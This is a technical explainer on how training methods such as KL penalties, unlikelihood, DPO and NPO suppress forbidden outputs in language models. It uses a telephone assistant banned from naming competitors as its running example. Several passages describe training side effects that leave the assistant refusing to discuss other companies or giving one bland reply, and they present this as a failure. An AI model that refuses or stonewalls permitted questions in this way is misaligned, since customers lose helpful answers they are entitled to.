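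It is uncertain how far this extends to the telephone company's assistant. Rana studied one fairly small model, and other sizes and training methods may produce different results. The questions also leave little room for a substitute. No other single word names the capital of France, so the model must either break the ban or give a wrong answer. High semantic pressure tends to coincide with the lack of an alternative in these questions, so the experiment can't separate their effects. An assistant writing a 100-word reply has more ways to avoid a competitor's name, but also more places to use it. Rana also tested each ban with no other requirement except the one-word format, so the results don't show whether seven requirements would raise the pressure, weaken the ban or do neither.

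### What a penalty does to the odds

For KL-regularised training, the effect of the starting probability has an exact form. The ideal result is the prior multiplied by $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ and rescaled:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for $R(y)$ and substituting the result into the training objective shows why:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

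The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model being trained, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian inference, with $e^{R/\beta}$ as the evidence. They use this reading to distinguish two ways a developer can fail, by choosing the wrong target or by choosing the right one and not reaching it.

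Now suppose that a response loses $\lambda$ if it contains the forbidden output and that rewards are otherwise equal. Every violating response has its weight multiplied by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$ relative to the others. If $v_0$ is the violation rate under the prior and $v$ the rate after ideal training, then

$$\frac{v}{1-v} = \frac{v_0}{1-v_0}\; e^{-\lambda/\beta}$$

The *odds* of a violation are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the penalty divides these odds by $e^{\lambda/\beta}$. With a prior of 90 per cent, the odds start at 9 to 1. To reach a violation rate of 0.1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 999, training has to divide them by 8,991, which takes a $\lambda/\beta$ of about 9.1, the natural logarithm of 8,991. With a prior of 5 per cent, the odds start at 1 to 19, so training has to divide them by only 52.6, which takes a $\lambda/\beta$ of about 4.0.

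| Violation rate under the prior | λ/β to reach 1% | λ/β to reach 0.1% | λ/β to reach 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 44% | 4.4 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 9.1 | 11.4 |

Each further tenfold cut in the output's rate adds about $2.3\beta$ to the required penalty, whatever the prior. With $\beta$ at 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*, reducing the rate to 0.1 per cent would require a penalty of 0.36 if the prior is 90 per cent and 0.16 if it is 5 per cent. In theory, then, a small penalty is enough to suppress even a very likely output.

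Likely outputs are hard to forbid because a developer normally sets one penalty for all prompts. If the penalty is just large enough to bring a 5 per cent prior down to 0.1 per cent, it leaves a violation rate of about 15 per cent on a prompt where the prior is 90 per cent. If one prompt in a hundred has a 90 per cent prior and the rest have a 5 per cent prior, the overall violation rate is about 0.25 per cent, but the rare prompts account for about 60 per cent of the violations.

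For a rule that applies only on instruction, the relevant prior is the model's behaviour with the rule already in the prompt. The row for 44 per cent therefore gives a rough idea of the penalty that Rana's high-pressure prompts would need, although that figure is an average and the prompts vary widely. A good instruction reduces the penalty needed, as would a change to pretraining that made the forbidden output less likely.

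The assumption of equal rewards often fails, because forbidden content can be useful. Any reward that a violation gains elsewhere offsets part of the penalty. Reply A, which named a competitor, lost 0.5 to the penalty but scored only 0.375 below reply B, and the exponent depends on that smaller difference.

### The price of satisfying every rule

A finite penalty leaves some probability on violations, so a developer who wants every constraint to hold in every response needs a different target. Many distributions qualify. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, chose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. Their method can also set a proportion, for example that half of a model's biographies should be about women. When every constraint applies to every response, the solution is

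$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,b(y)}{Z}, \qquad b(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} c_i(y), \qquad Z = P_{\pi_0}(\text{all } k \text{ constraints hold})$$

This distribution is the prior conditioned on full compliance. It multiplies the probability of every compliant response by the same factor, $1/Z$. Korbak and colleagues took the never-curse target from this line of work, and this distribution extends that target to $k$ constraints.

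The common factor makes the cost easy to calculate:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi^*(y) \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = \log \frac{1}{Z} = -\log Z$$

The minimum KL divergence from the prior needed to enforce all the constraints exactly is minus the natural logarithm of the prior probability that they all hold, measured in nats. If 5 per cent of the prior's outputs break a ban, enforcing it takes 0.05 nats; if 90 per cent do, it takes 2.3. If a model satisfied eight rules together in 5.7 per cent of responses, the average in Vasileva's test, enforcing all eight would take 2.9 nats.

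The same probability, $Z$, determines how many responses must be drawn until one passes, which is $1/Z$ on average. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) required the word "amazing" in short passages from Gemma-2B, a small open model. They needed about 435 attempts for each success, so $-\ln Z$ was about 6.1 nats.

The number of rules matters only through this joint probability, which splits into two parts:

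$$-\log P(\text{all}) = -\log P(\text{requirements}) - \log P(\text{ban} \mid \text{requirements})$$

The last term is the extra divergence from the original model that the ban causes once the requirements hold, and it can differ greatly from the divergence the ban causes alone. Suppose 95 per cent of the telephone company's replies avoid naming a competitor, but only 10 per cent do so among replies that fully answer a question about cheaper plans. The ban causes a divergence of 0.05 nats alone, but adds 2.3 nats when the requirements for that question already hold. The order of the rules does not change the total, since adding constraints in stages leads to the same distribution as imposing them together, as Khalifa and colleagues show.

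*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that, with a binary reward such as the conjunctive one, the best solution to the KL-regularised objective approaches the conditioned prior as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. At a $\beta$ of 0.04, the solution is already extremely close. The reward multiplies the odds of full compliance by $e^{25}$, so a model that initially passed 5.7 per cent of the time would fail less than once in a billion responses after training. No experiment so far has produced a result like this, so at least one of the assumptions behind the formula must fail badly in practice.

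### Where real training departs from the formula

The derivation assumes that the model can represent any distribution. Kim and colleagues prove that this isn't always possible. Assuming the widely accepted conjecture that P ≠ NP, they construct a model and an easily checked constraint for which no efficient model that writes token by token matches the conditioned prior. Their simpler example is a ban on the token "bad". Fine-tuning on texts without the token makes it rarer but never reduces its probability to zero. Deleting the token at each step enforces the ban, but the resulting distribution differs from the conditioned prior. The model still produces phrases that usually lead to "bad" as often as before and has to finish them with another word, whereas conditioning makes the phrases themselves less likely.

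Training can fall far short of a requirement that a model rarely meets beforehand. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 4,100 passages that contained "amazing". At the point in training when the model best predicted unseen passages of the same kind, only 56 per cent of its own outputs contained the word, and it exceeded that rate only by overfitting its training examples. In another experiment, they used their own method and aimed to make every biography about one profession and half of them about women. Science biographies rose from 1.2 to 74.7 per cent and sports biographies from 17.5 to 92.9 per cent. Among the four professions they tried, those with lower starting rates also had lower final rates. A ban on something a model nearly always produces is statistically similar to these requirements, because few of the model's original outputs comply with it.

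A model that can't reach the target may also end up as a poor substitute for it. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One imperfect model stays close to the conditioned prior and produces a valid output 93 per cent of the time. Another puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single output and produces a valid one 98 per cent of the time. With Dymetman's numbers, the second model scores higher on the training objective whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.064. Similarly, when Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 with a KL penalty to write very positive text, one sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism made up 4,418 of 10,000 samples.

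*ARMOR* (2026) attributes such collapse to the direction of the KL penalty. This penalty discourages the model from writing text that is unlikely under the reference model, but not from dropping text that is likely under it. An assistant could therefore obey the competitor rule by giving the same bland reply to every question about rival companies, and incur little penalty. Raising $\beta$ to 1.0 didn't solve the problem in the *ARMOR* experiments, because the penalty then discouraged every change alike.

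Training programs often implement the KL term in a way that departs from the formula. They estimate the divergence from samples, because computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible response. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the version popularised by GRPO gives biased updates and doesn't optimise the intended objective. Another common version has an average effect of zero, so it doesn't restrain the model on average, whatever $\beta$ the developer sets. In the paper's experiments, which trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, unbiased versions performed better, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. When a recipe leaves out the KL term, the objective doesn't favour any of the many distributions that earn full reward, so the outcome depends on which one the updates happen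 to reach.

GRPO also changes what the penalty does. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses a reward that is either 1 or 0. If $p$ is the current pass rate, dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap between the advantages of passing and failing responses equal to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. After an ideal update, the new pass rate $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)+\varepsilon}}\right)$$

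where $p_0$ is the pass rate under the prior and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the reward depends only on the prohibition, $\lambda$ cancels out, and a developer who doubles it changes nothing. The gap is 2 when half the responses pass and about 32 when 99.9 per cent do, so each remaining violation receives a heavier penalty as violations become rarer. Mroueh uses the exact KL divergence and leaves out the limits that GRPO normally places on the size of each update. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that GRPO's stable solutions don't combine the reward and the prior in the exponential form at all.

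All these formulas also treat the violation rate as known, but a training run has to find violations by sampling. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, about 94 per cent of groups of 64 responses contain no violation. If the reward depends only on the ban, these groups provide no training signal, and a larger penalty doesn't help because they contain nothing to penalise.

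## What happens when training lowers the probability of forbidden text directly?

Training that directly lowers the probability of forbidden text makes that text rarer. But the lost probability has to go to other text, and most of these methods give a developer little control over which text gains it. In one test of bans that apply only when the model is instructed to follow them, a model's violation rate fell from 34 to 15 per cent, which is still far too high for a company that wants a competitor's name never to appear.

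The direct approach can also target violations that are too rare for reinforcement learning to sample. A developer who supplies the forbidden text can compute and reduce its probability at any point in a reply, even if the model would write it only once in a thousand replies.

### Unlikelihood training

Ordinary training minimises $-\log p$ for the token that actually comes next in a text, which makes that token more likely. In 2019 Welleck and colleagues added a term that works in the opposite direction on tokens that should not come next. At position $t$, with $C_t$ as the set of unwanted tokens, their loss is

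$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p(x_t) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr)$$

The unlikelihood term, $-\log(1-p)$, is zero when the model gives an unwanted token probability $p = 0$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. The weight $\alpha$ sets the term's importance relative to ordinary training.

The goal was to reduce repetition. A 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles tended to fall into loops, and 44.2 per cent of the four-word sequences in its continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6 per cent in human text. At each position, the token-level form of the method lowers the probability of every word that has already appeared in the passage, except the correct next word. This reduced duplicates only to 28.3 per cent. One likely reason is that training on human text never exposes the model to the loops it generates.

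In the sequence-level form, the model continues a 50-word passage for 100 words, and the loss penalises every word of its continuation that belongs to a repeated phrase. After 1,500 further updates, about half of which used this loss, duplicates fell to 5.8 per cent. The reduction is 87 per cent when the old and new models both use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and about 98 per cent when both use beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations at once. The paper's headline figure of 97 per cent compares the old model under greedy decoding with the new model under beam search.

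Penalising random words produces some of this effect too. When Welleck and colleagues penalised a random tenth of the words in the model's continuations, repeated or not, duplicates still fell by 41 per cent. Penalising whatever a model writes probably makes it less confident in general, which would make it less likely to get stuck repeating itself. An experiment on a particular ban therefore needs a similar control to show that the model has learned that ban.

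### Where the lost probability goes

A model gives each token a raw score, its logit, and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one. Let $p$ be the probability of the forbidden token and $p_j$ the probability of any other token $j$. Differentiating the unlikelihood term with respect to the logits gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_{\text{forbidden}}} = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_j} = \frac{-p\,p_j}{1-p}$$

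Training moves each logit against its gradient. The forbidden token's logit falls by an amount proportional to $p$, and every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own probability. Suppose three words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a developer forbids the first. The table shows the effect of adjusting the logits directly with a step size of 1.

| | Forbidden word | Likelier alternative | Less likely alternative |
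|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Gradient | 0.60 | −0.45 | −0.15 |
| After one step | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| After five steps | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Prior conditioned on the ban | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The more likely alternative gets 89 per cent of the probability freed by the first step, though it began with only three-quarters of the permitted probability. By the fifth step its probability has passed 0.75, the value it would have under the prior conditioned on avoiding the forbidden word, even though the forbidden word still has some probability. So unlikelihood training doesn't lead to the conditioned prior. If the telephone assistant's most likely alternative to naming a competitor is a refusal to discuss other companies, this loss will strengthen the refusal at the expense of more helpful answers.

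An experiment in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) shows some sign of this. It used the loss to make a chatbot rely less on common words. At one setting, the most common class of words fell by 6.1 percentage points as a share of the chatbot's output, and the next most common class rose by 5.3. The two rarest classes together rose by only 0.9 points, though they had made up 44 per cent of the words outside the most common class. The penalty also varied from word to word, so the shape of the gradient may not be the only cause.

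The ordinary likelihood term helps because it directs probability toward the correct word. Suppose the correct word in the example is the least likely of the three, and $\alpha$ is 1. One step on the full loss then lowers the forbidden word from 0.60 to 0.22 and raises the correct word from 0.10 to 0.35. The remaining word also rises, from 0.30 to 0.43. Welleck and colleagues show that when $\alpha$ is 1, words that are neither correct nor forbidden become more likely whenever the forbidden word has a probability above 0.5.

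The unlikelihood gradient also shrinks along with $p$, so progress slows as the forbidden word becomes rarer. In the simplified example, reducing the word's probability from 10 to 1 per cent takes roughly 45 to 90 steps, depending on how concentrated the other probabilities are, and reducing it from 1 to 0.1 per cent takes roughly 450 to 900. Under the ideal KL-regularised solution, each tenfold cut instead requires the same addition to the penalty. These step counts are only illustrative, because real training adjusts parameters that all contexts share and most optimisers rescale small gradients. Still, the loss is much better at reducing a common output than at eliminating a rare one.

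### Contradictions and negation

Many prohibitions concern meaning, which is harder to list than words. Li and colleagues extended unlikelihood training to contradictions, using pairs of sentences that people had labelled as consistent or contradictory. They trained a chatbot normally on consistent replies and applied the unlikelihood term to every token of the contradictory ones.

They measured the effect with perplexity, the inverse of the (geometric) average probability that a model gives to each token of a text, so a higher perplexity means a less likely text. Before this training, contradictory replies had a perplexity of 12.5, and neutral replies, which neither followed from the earlier sentence nor contradicted it, had 36.7. Contradictions were more likely probably because they tend to reuse the words of the sentence they contradict. After training, the perplexity of contradictions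 was 248.9 and that of neutral replies was 39.4. Given one reply of each kind, the model gave the neutral one a higher probability 78 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent.

The improvement was smaller in full conversations, where the perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5. These figures also cover only replies that the experimenters supplied. They show that the model became less likely to produce those contradictions, but they don't measure how often it contradicted itself when writing freely, as a violation rate would.

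BERTNOT, a later variant of BERT, used the same loss to teach negation. The loss lowered the probability that the model would fill a gap in a negated sentence with the word from the original sentence. A model that ignores "not" will complete "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", much as a model that ignores a ban will give the forbidden answer.

### Do the gradients explode?

Penalising every token of a bad reply also penalises the harmless ones, which make up most of it. For example, "I love running" may contradict an earlier statement, but training should not make the model less likely to write "I". Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) make this objection to unlikelihood training in *Negative Self-Distillation*. They add that its unbounded loss makes gradients explode on tokens to which the model assigns very high probability, such as punctuation.

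Their alternative reverses distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's probabilities. For each mathematics problem, the model writes a description of a careless student who would get it wrong. A frozen copy of the model reads this description and acts as a negative teacher, while a second frozen copy sees only the problem. As the student model writes its own solution, a gate compares the two copies on each token $y_t$:

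$$G_t = \max\bigl(0,\; \pi_{\text{neg}}(y_t) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\bigr)$$

A comma that is equally likely under both copies has a gate of zero, so it isn't penalized. If a word has a probability of 0.2 normally and 0.5 under the careless description, its gate is 0.3. The gated penalty is $G_t/(2-p)$, which can't exceed 1. A KL term with a weight of 0.01 keeps the student close to its starting point.

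The claim about exploding gradients is wrong. The loss and its derivative with respect to $p$ both go to infinity as $p$ approaches 1, but converting logits to probabilities contributes a factor of $1-p$ that cancels this growth in the gradient. The gradient on the forbidden logit is therefore $p$, which is at most 1. The gradients on the other logits are all negative and add up to $-p$, so none of them can explode either. The appendix to Pei and colleagues' paper contains the same result for the forbidden logit. Software might still fail if it rounded $p$ to exactly 1 and took the logarithm of zero, but that is a problem of numerical precision. Unlikelihood does act most strongly on the tokens that the model is surest of, which is a reasonable worry when those are ordinary tokens such as commas.

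When the confident token is the forbidden output, however, the developer wants a strong effect. The next table compares the gradient on the unwanted logit under three losses. The bounded penalty comes from negative self-distillation, with the gate fully open. The last column shows the crudest method, minimising $\log p$, which people often call gradient ascent because it reverses ordinary training.

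| Probability of the unwanted token | Unlikelihood | Bounded penalty | Minimising log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The bounded penalty has its greatest effect at a probability of two-thirds and almost none near 1. When bans failed on Rana's high-pressure prompts, the forbidden word still had a probability of about 0.86 at the last layer. At that probability, the bounded penalty is about nine times weaker than unlikelihood. It therefore largely preserves the model's most confident predictions, including forbidden outputs that training should suppress.

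Minimising $\log p$ has the same weakness when $p$ is close to 1. Pei and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on wrong answers alone did not change the behaviours a model was highly confident in. This may be because a wrong answer has little effect on a token that the model was nearly certain to write, as the last column shows.

Nobody has yet shown that the gate would help with prohibitions. The experiments trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and did not test forbidden outputs. They raised average scores over seven benchmarks by 2.3 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 7.5 at 4 billion and 6.0 at 8 billion. The gate also filters less cleanly than the description implies. On average, it gave style tokens between 2.6 and 3.5 times as much weight as tokens that mattered to the task, compared with 5.4 times for ordinary self-distillation. Replacing the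 careless student with an irrelevant Wikipedia passage worked nearly as well as the default version. As with the random penalties in the repetition experiment, much of the benefit may come from discouraging confident text in general.

### From single tokens to pairs

Unlikelihood specifies what should become less likely, but nothing in the term itself refers to a better alternative. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, built the comparison into the loss. With one unwanted token $c$ and correct token $x_t$, the contrastive term is

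$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}} = \log\bigl(1 + e^{\,a_c - a_{x_t}}\bigr)$$

The contrastive token loss of Jiang and colleagues depends only on the gap between the logits of the correct token and an unwanted one, so it raises the first, lowers the second and leaves the rest alone. On a small GPT-2 model, it cut duplicated four-word sequences from 50.9 per cent to 0.8 per cent, while the combined token and sequence forms of unlikelihood training cut them to 14.4 per cent. Jiang and colleagues describe the effect on perplexity as minor, which holds for passages of 512 tokens. On passages of 50 tokens, however, perplexity rose from 26.0 to 64.0, while unlikelihood training raised it only to 27.4.

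*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies a similar comparison to whole replies. The training data consist of a prompt, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$. The loss follows from the KL-regularised optimum, which links each reply's reward to its change in probability:

$$R(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

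DPO assumes that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(R(y_w) - R(y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The term $\beta\log Z$, which nobody can compute in practice, cancels in the subtraction. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training gives

$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m)$$

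The margin $m$ starts at zero and grows as the preferred reply gains on the rejected one, relative to where each began. The gradient is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\bigl[\nabla\log\pi(y_w) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l)\bigr]$$

Each update makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ shrinks the update when the margin $m$ is large. Training requires only pairs of preferred and rejected replies, with no reward model, verifier or fresh samples.

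### The pink elephant experiment

*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) studies chatbots that are instructed to avoid one subject, the "pink elephant", and discuss another, the "grey elephant", instead. The name comes from the fact that people told not to think of a pink elephant are liable to think of one. In the paper's example, a chatbot that advises on British universities must not discuss American ones. Castricato, Lile and colleagues wanted a model that would obey whatever ban appeared in its instructions, so that developers would not need to train a new model for every competitor's name they want to ban.

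GPT-4 produced about 2,500 pairs of rival subjects, such as Nike and Adidas. For each pair, StableBeluga2-70B, an open model, planned and wrote conversations that drifted from the permitted subject to the forbidden one and ended with a reply that broke the ban. The same model then criticised that reply and rewrote it without the forbidden subject. The original was labelled as rejected and the revision as preferred. The researchers hid the plan from the model during the rewriting, because otherwise it tended to leave the forbidden subject in. They also discarded any conversation in which the forbidden subject came up too early, was missing from the original reply or remained after the revision. This left 162,000 conversations. The subjects used for testing did not appear in training.

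They trained two OpenHermes models with DPO, setting $\beta$ at 0.5 to keep them close to their original behaviour, and compared them with models that had only the instruction. The figures are the share of final replies that mentioned the forbidden subject in conversations designed to lead to it.

| Model | No ban in the prompt (%) | Ban in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33 | 36 |
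| OpenHermes 7B with DPO | 34 | 17 |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34 | 34 |
| OpenHermes 13B with DPO | 34 | 15 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33 | 25 |
| GPT-4 | 33 | 13 |

In the column without the ban, both trained models mentioned the subject as often as before training, so they hadn't forgotten it or learned to avoid it everywhere. They had learned to follow the instruction, even for subjects they had never seen banned, which is the right kind of change for a rule like the telephone company's.

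The size of the change is less impressive. DPO reduced the 13B model's odds of a violation by a factor of 2.9. In an ideal KL-regularised model, a penalty of about $1.1\beta$ would have the same effect, and reducing a violation rate of 34 per cent to 1 per cent would require about $3.9\beta$.

Some of the remaining violations may be harmless. GPT-4, the judge, checked for any direct or indirect mention of the forbidden subject. The paper's example of good behaviour is a reply that declines to answer questions about American universities, which would count as a mention under a strict reading. GPT-4's verdicts matched those of two human annotators on 98.5 and 94.5 per cent of 200 replies, but the annotators were answering the same question, so the agreement doesn't show whether checking for mentions is the right test.

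It is also unclear how much the rejected replies contributed. The comparison models had the instruction but no comparable training, and Castricato and colleagues did not include a model trained only on the revised replies, which might have shown much of the same improvement. The task was relatively easy in one respect because every prompt supplied a permitted subject. The telephone assistant's rule covers what to leave out but not what to say instead.

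### When the preferred reply loses probability too

The DPO loss falls as the margin $m$ widens, however the margin arises. Suppose the preferred reply becomes $e$ times more likely and the rejected one $e$ times less likely, which makes $m$ equal to 2. The loss is the same if the preferred reply instead falls to 37 per cent of its original probability and the rejected one to 5 per cent. Both replies are then less likely than before, and some third reply that appears nowhere in the data has become more likely.

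Razin and colleagues named this *likelihood displacement*. It can't happen if a model is free to adjust the logits of the two replies separately, because the preferred one would then always rise. It happens because replies share parameters, so that similar replies tend to move together. Imagine that a single internal quantity $h$ affects the scores of three answers to a question about cheaper plans:

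| Answer | Effect of h on its score | Probability before | Probability after lowering h by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Orange (rejected) | +2h | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Mentions cheaper rivals without naming them (preferred) | +h | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Refuses to discuss other companies | −h | 0.10 | 0.59 |

To widen the margin, training has to lower $h$, which reduces the probability of the rejected answer more than that of the preferred one. The preferred answer goes from half as likely as the rejected answer to 1.4 times as likely, so the loss falls. But customers now get the preferred answer less often than before, and usually get a refusal. A real model has thousands of quantities like $h$ and can often separate two answers without this side effect. The risk is greatest when the two answers are very similar, as they tend to be when one is a light revision of the other.

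The violation rate would not show this shift towards refusals. In the pink elephant experiment, Castricato and colleagues read samples of the replies and found that the models usually changed the subject gracefully, which is some evidence that these models hadn't shifted to refusing.

Ren and Sutherland described a related problem, the *squeezing effect*, which arises when training lowers the probability of text that was already unlikely. Minimising $\log p$ lowers the unwanted token's logit by $1-p$ and raises every other logit by that token's own probability. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and training penalises the last, one step of size 1 changes them to 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.002. The penalised token lost less than 0.01, but the most likely token gained 0.08, nearly all of it from the two other unpenalised tokens. Repeating the step concentrates the probability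 further on the most likely token. Unlikelihood would barely have changed these probabilities, because its gradient on a token with a probability of 0.01 is only 0.01.

DPO partly avoids this problem. At the first token where the preferred and rejected replies differ, the preferred reply's gradient cancels the rejected reply's effect on tokens other than those two. After that point, the text before each token differs between the replies, so the model learns from the rejected one only that each of its tokens should be less likely. Rejected replies written by another model can make this worse, because the model in training may have given them low probability from the start. In the pink elephant data, StableBeluga wrote all the rejected replies, while the models in training were from the OpenHermes family.

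*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) is a way to slow the damage when there is no preferred reply at all. Its original purpose was unlearning, meaning the removal of specific training material from a finished model. It keeps only the rejected half of the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The gradient equals that of minimising $\log\pi(y)$, multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r = \pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$. This factor is 1 at the start. With $\beta$ at 0.5, it falls to 0.18 when the text is a hundred times less likely than at the start, and to 0.02 when the text is ten thousand times less likely. The updates therefore shrink towards zero instead of driving the logit down indefinitely.

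But the factor depends on the ratio of the output's current probability to its original one, not on how likely it still is. After a hundredfold cut, an output that began at 90 per cent and one that began at 1 per cent both get a factor of 0.18, although the first still appears in 0.9 per cent of replies and the second in 0.01 per cent. Outputs that were likely before training therefore remain harder to suppress with this method too. The loss also contains no preferred reply, so what the model will produce instead is as uncertain as with unlikelihood.

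A developer can fix part of this by adding the ordinary loss, $-\log\pi(y_w)$, to DPO, which penalises any drop in the preferred reply's probability. A KL term also restrains training, and Pei and colleagues found theirs essential despite its small weight. When they removed it, the 4-billion-parameter model drifted from its starting point in sharp swings, and around the 120th step the gate almost stopped identifying tokens to penalise. Their training penalised only text that the model had just written, so avoiding another model's replies is evidently not enough to keep negative training stable.

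### More than one rule

Nearly all these experiments trained a model to avoid one kind of output at a time. Adding a second prohibition can change the effect of the first. Jiang and colleagues point out that when unlikelihood penalises several tokens at the same position, it may raise the logit of one that it should lower. The gradient on forbidden token $i$ becomes

$$p_i\left(1 - \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{p_j}{1-p_j}\right)$$

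where the sum covers the other forbidden tokens. If any of those has a probability above one-half, the bracket is negative and token $i$ becomes more likely. In the three-word example, suppose the developer forbids both the word at 0.6 and the word at 0.3. One step of size 1 lowers the first to 0.48 but raises the second to 0.39. It reaches 0.40 on the next step and only then begins to fall.

Jiang and colleagues analysed the unlikelihood term alone. Adding the ordinary likelihood term with $\alpha$ at 1 makes the problem rarer, since another forbidden token would then need a probability above two-thirds to cause it alone. A simple way to avoid the problem entirely is to penalise the total probability of all the forbidden tokens, $-\log(1 - \sum_i p_i)$, because the gradient on each forbidden logit is then $p_i$, which is never negative.

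Li and colleagues compared using one penalty with using two by training chatbots not to copy phrases from the conversation so far, not to repeat phrases within a reply, or both. The table shows the share of phrases that the chatbots copied or repeated in two sets of conversations, one based on invented personalities (ConvAI2) and one based on Wikipedia.

| Penalty in training | ConvAI2: copied (%) | ConvAI2: repeated (%) | Wikipedia: copied (%) | Wikipedia: repeated (%) |
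|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 2.1 | 44.1 | 1.4 |
| Copying only | 3.3 | 0.7 | 22.9 | 3.7 |
| Repetition only | 9.8 | 0.05 | 42.6 | 0.1 |
| Both | 3.5 | 0.2 | 31.3 | 0.9 |

In every column, training on both penalties reduced each fault less than training on that fault's penalty alone. The difference was slight for copying in ConvAI2 but large in the Wikipedia conversations, where the two penalties together removed only about 60 per cent as much copying as the copying penalty alone. In those conversations, the copying penalty alone also raised repetition from 1.4 to 3.7 per cent, perhaps because a chatbot that can't borrow phrases from its source material reuses its own. The experiment doesn't show whether the two penalties conflict or only dilute each other. If they only dilute each other, longer training or larger weights would help. The experiment also included only two prohibitions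 and no other rules.

Training on preference pairs can unintentionally affect how a model follows the other rules. DPO compares the probabilities of entire replies, so it favours everything in the preferred reply, not just the part that made it preferable. Of the telephone company's two imperfect replies, a developer concerned about the ban would mark B as preferred and A, which names Orange, as rejected. DPO would then train the model to avoid the competitor's name, but also to omit the cancellation period and the help link, as B does.

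The obvious precaution is to use only preferred replies that satisfy all eight rules. At the average success rate in Vasileva's test, a developer would need about 18 attempts to find each one. Revising a bad reply takes less work, but removing a sentence about Orange may leave the reply under 60 words or break the numbered list, so a verifier has to recheck every rule. Castricato and colleagues filtered their revisions only for the forbidden subject, because the only other rule in their prompts was to discuss the permitted subject. They left bans on two or more subjects at once to future work.

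## Does rewarding only complete compliance work?

Rewarding only complete compliance works if the model already produces some fully compliant responses, but training stalls if they are too rare to find. Two papers found that rewarding partial success works about as well or slightly better, while a third found a clear advantage for the all-or-nothing reward. The papers' main results combine prohibitions with other constraints, so they are only indirect evidence about forbidden outputs.

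The all-pass reward is appealing because a developer doesn't have to choose weights or penalties, and a reply can't make up for naming a competitor by including the help link. The average reward also equals the all-pass rate, which the telephone company wants to raise.

### How often a group contains a success

If a model satisfies each of eight constraints in 60 per cent of its responses, and the failures are independent, it satisfies all eight in $0.6^8$, or 1.7 per cent, of responses. In a GRPO group of eight responses, the chance that none satisfies all eight constraints is $(1 - 0.017)^8$, or about 87 per cent, and the model learns nothing from such a group.

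| Each constraint satisfied (%) | All eight satisfied (%) | Groups of eight with no success (%) | Chance that the other seven hold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.7 | 87 | 2.8 |
| 80 | 16.8 | 23 | 21 |
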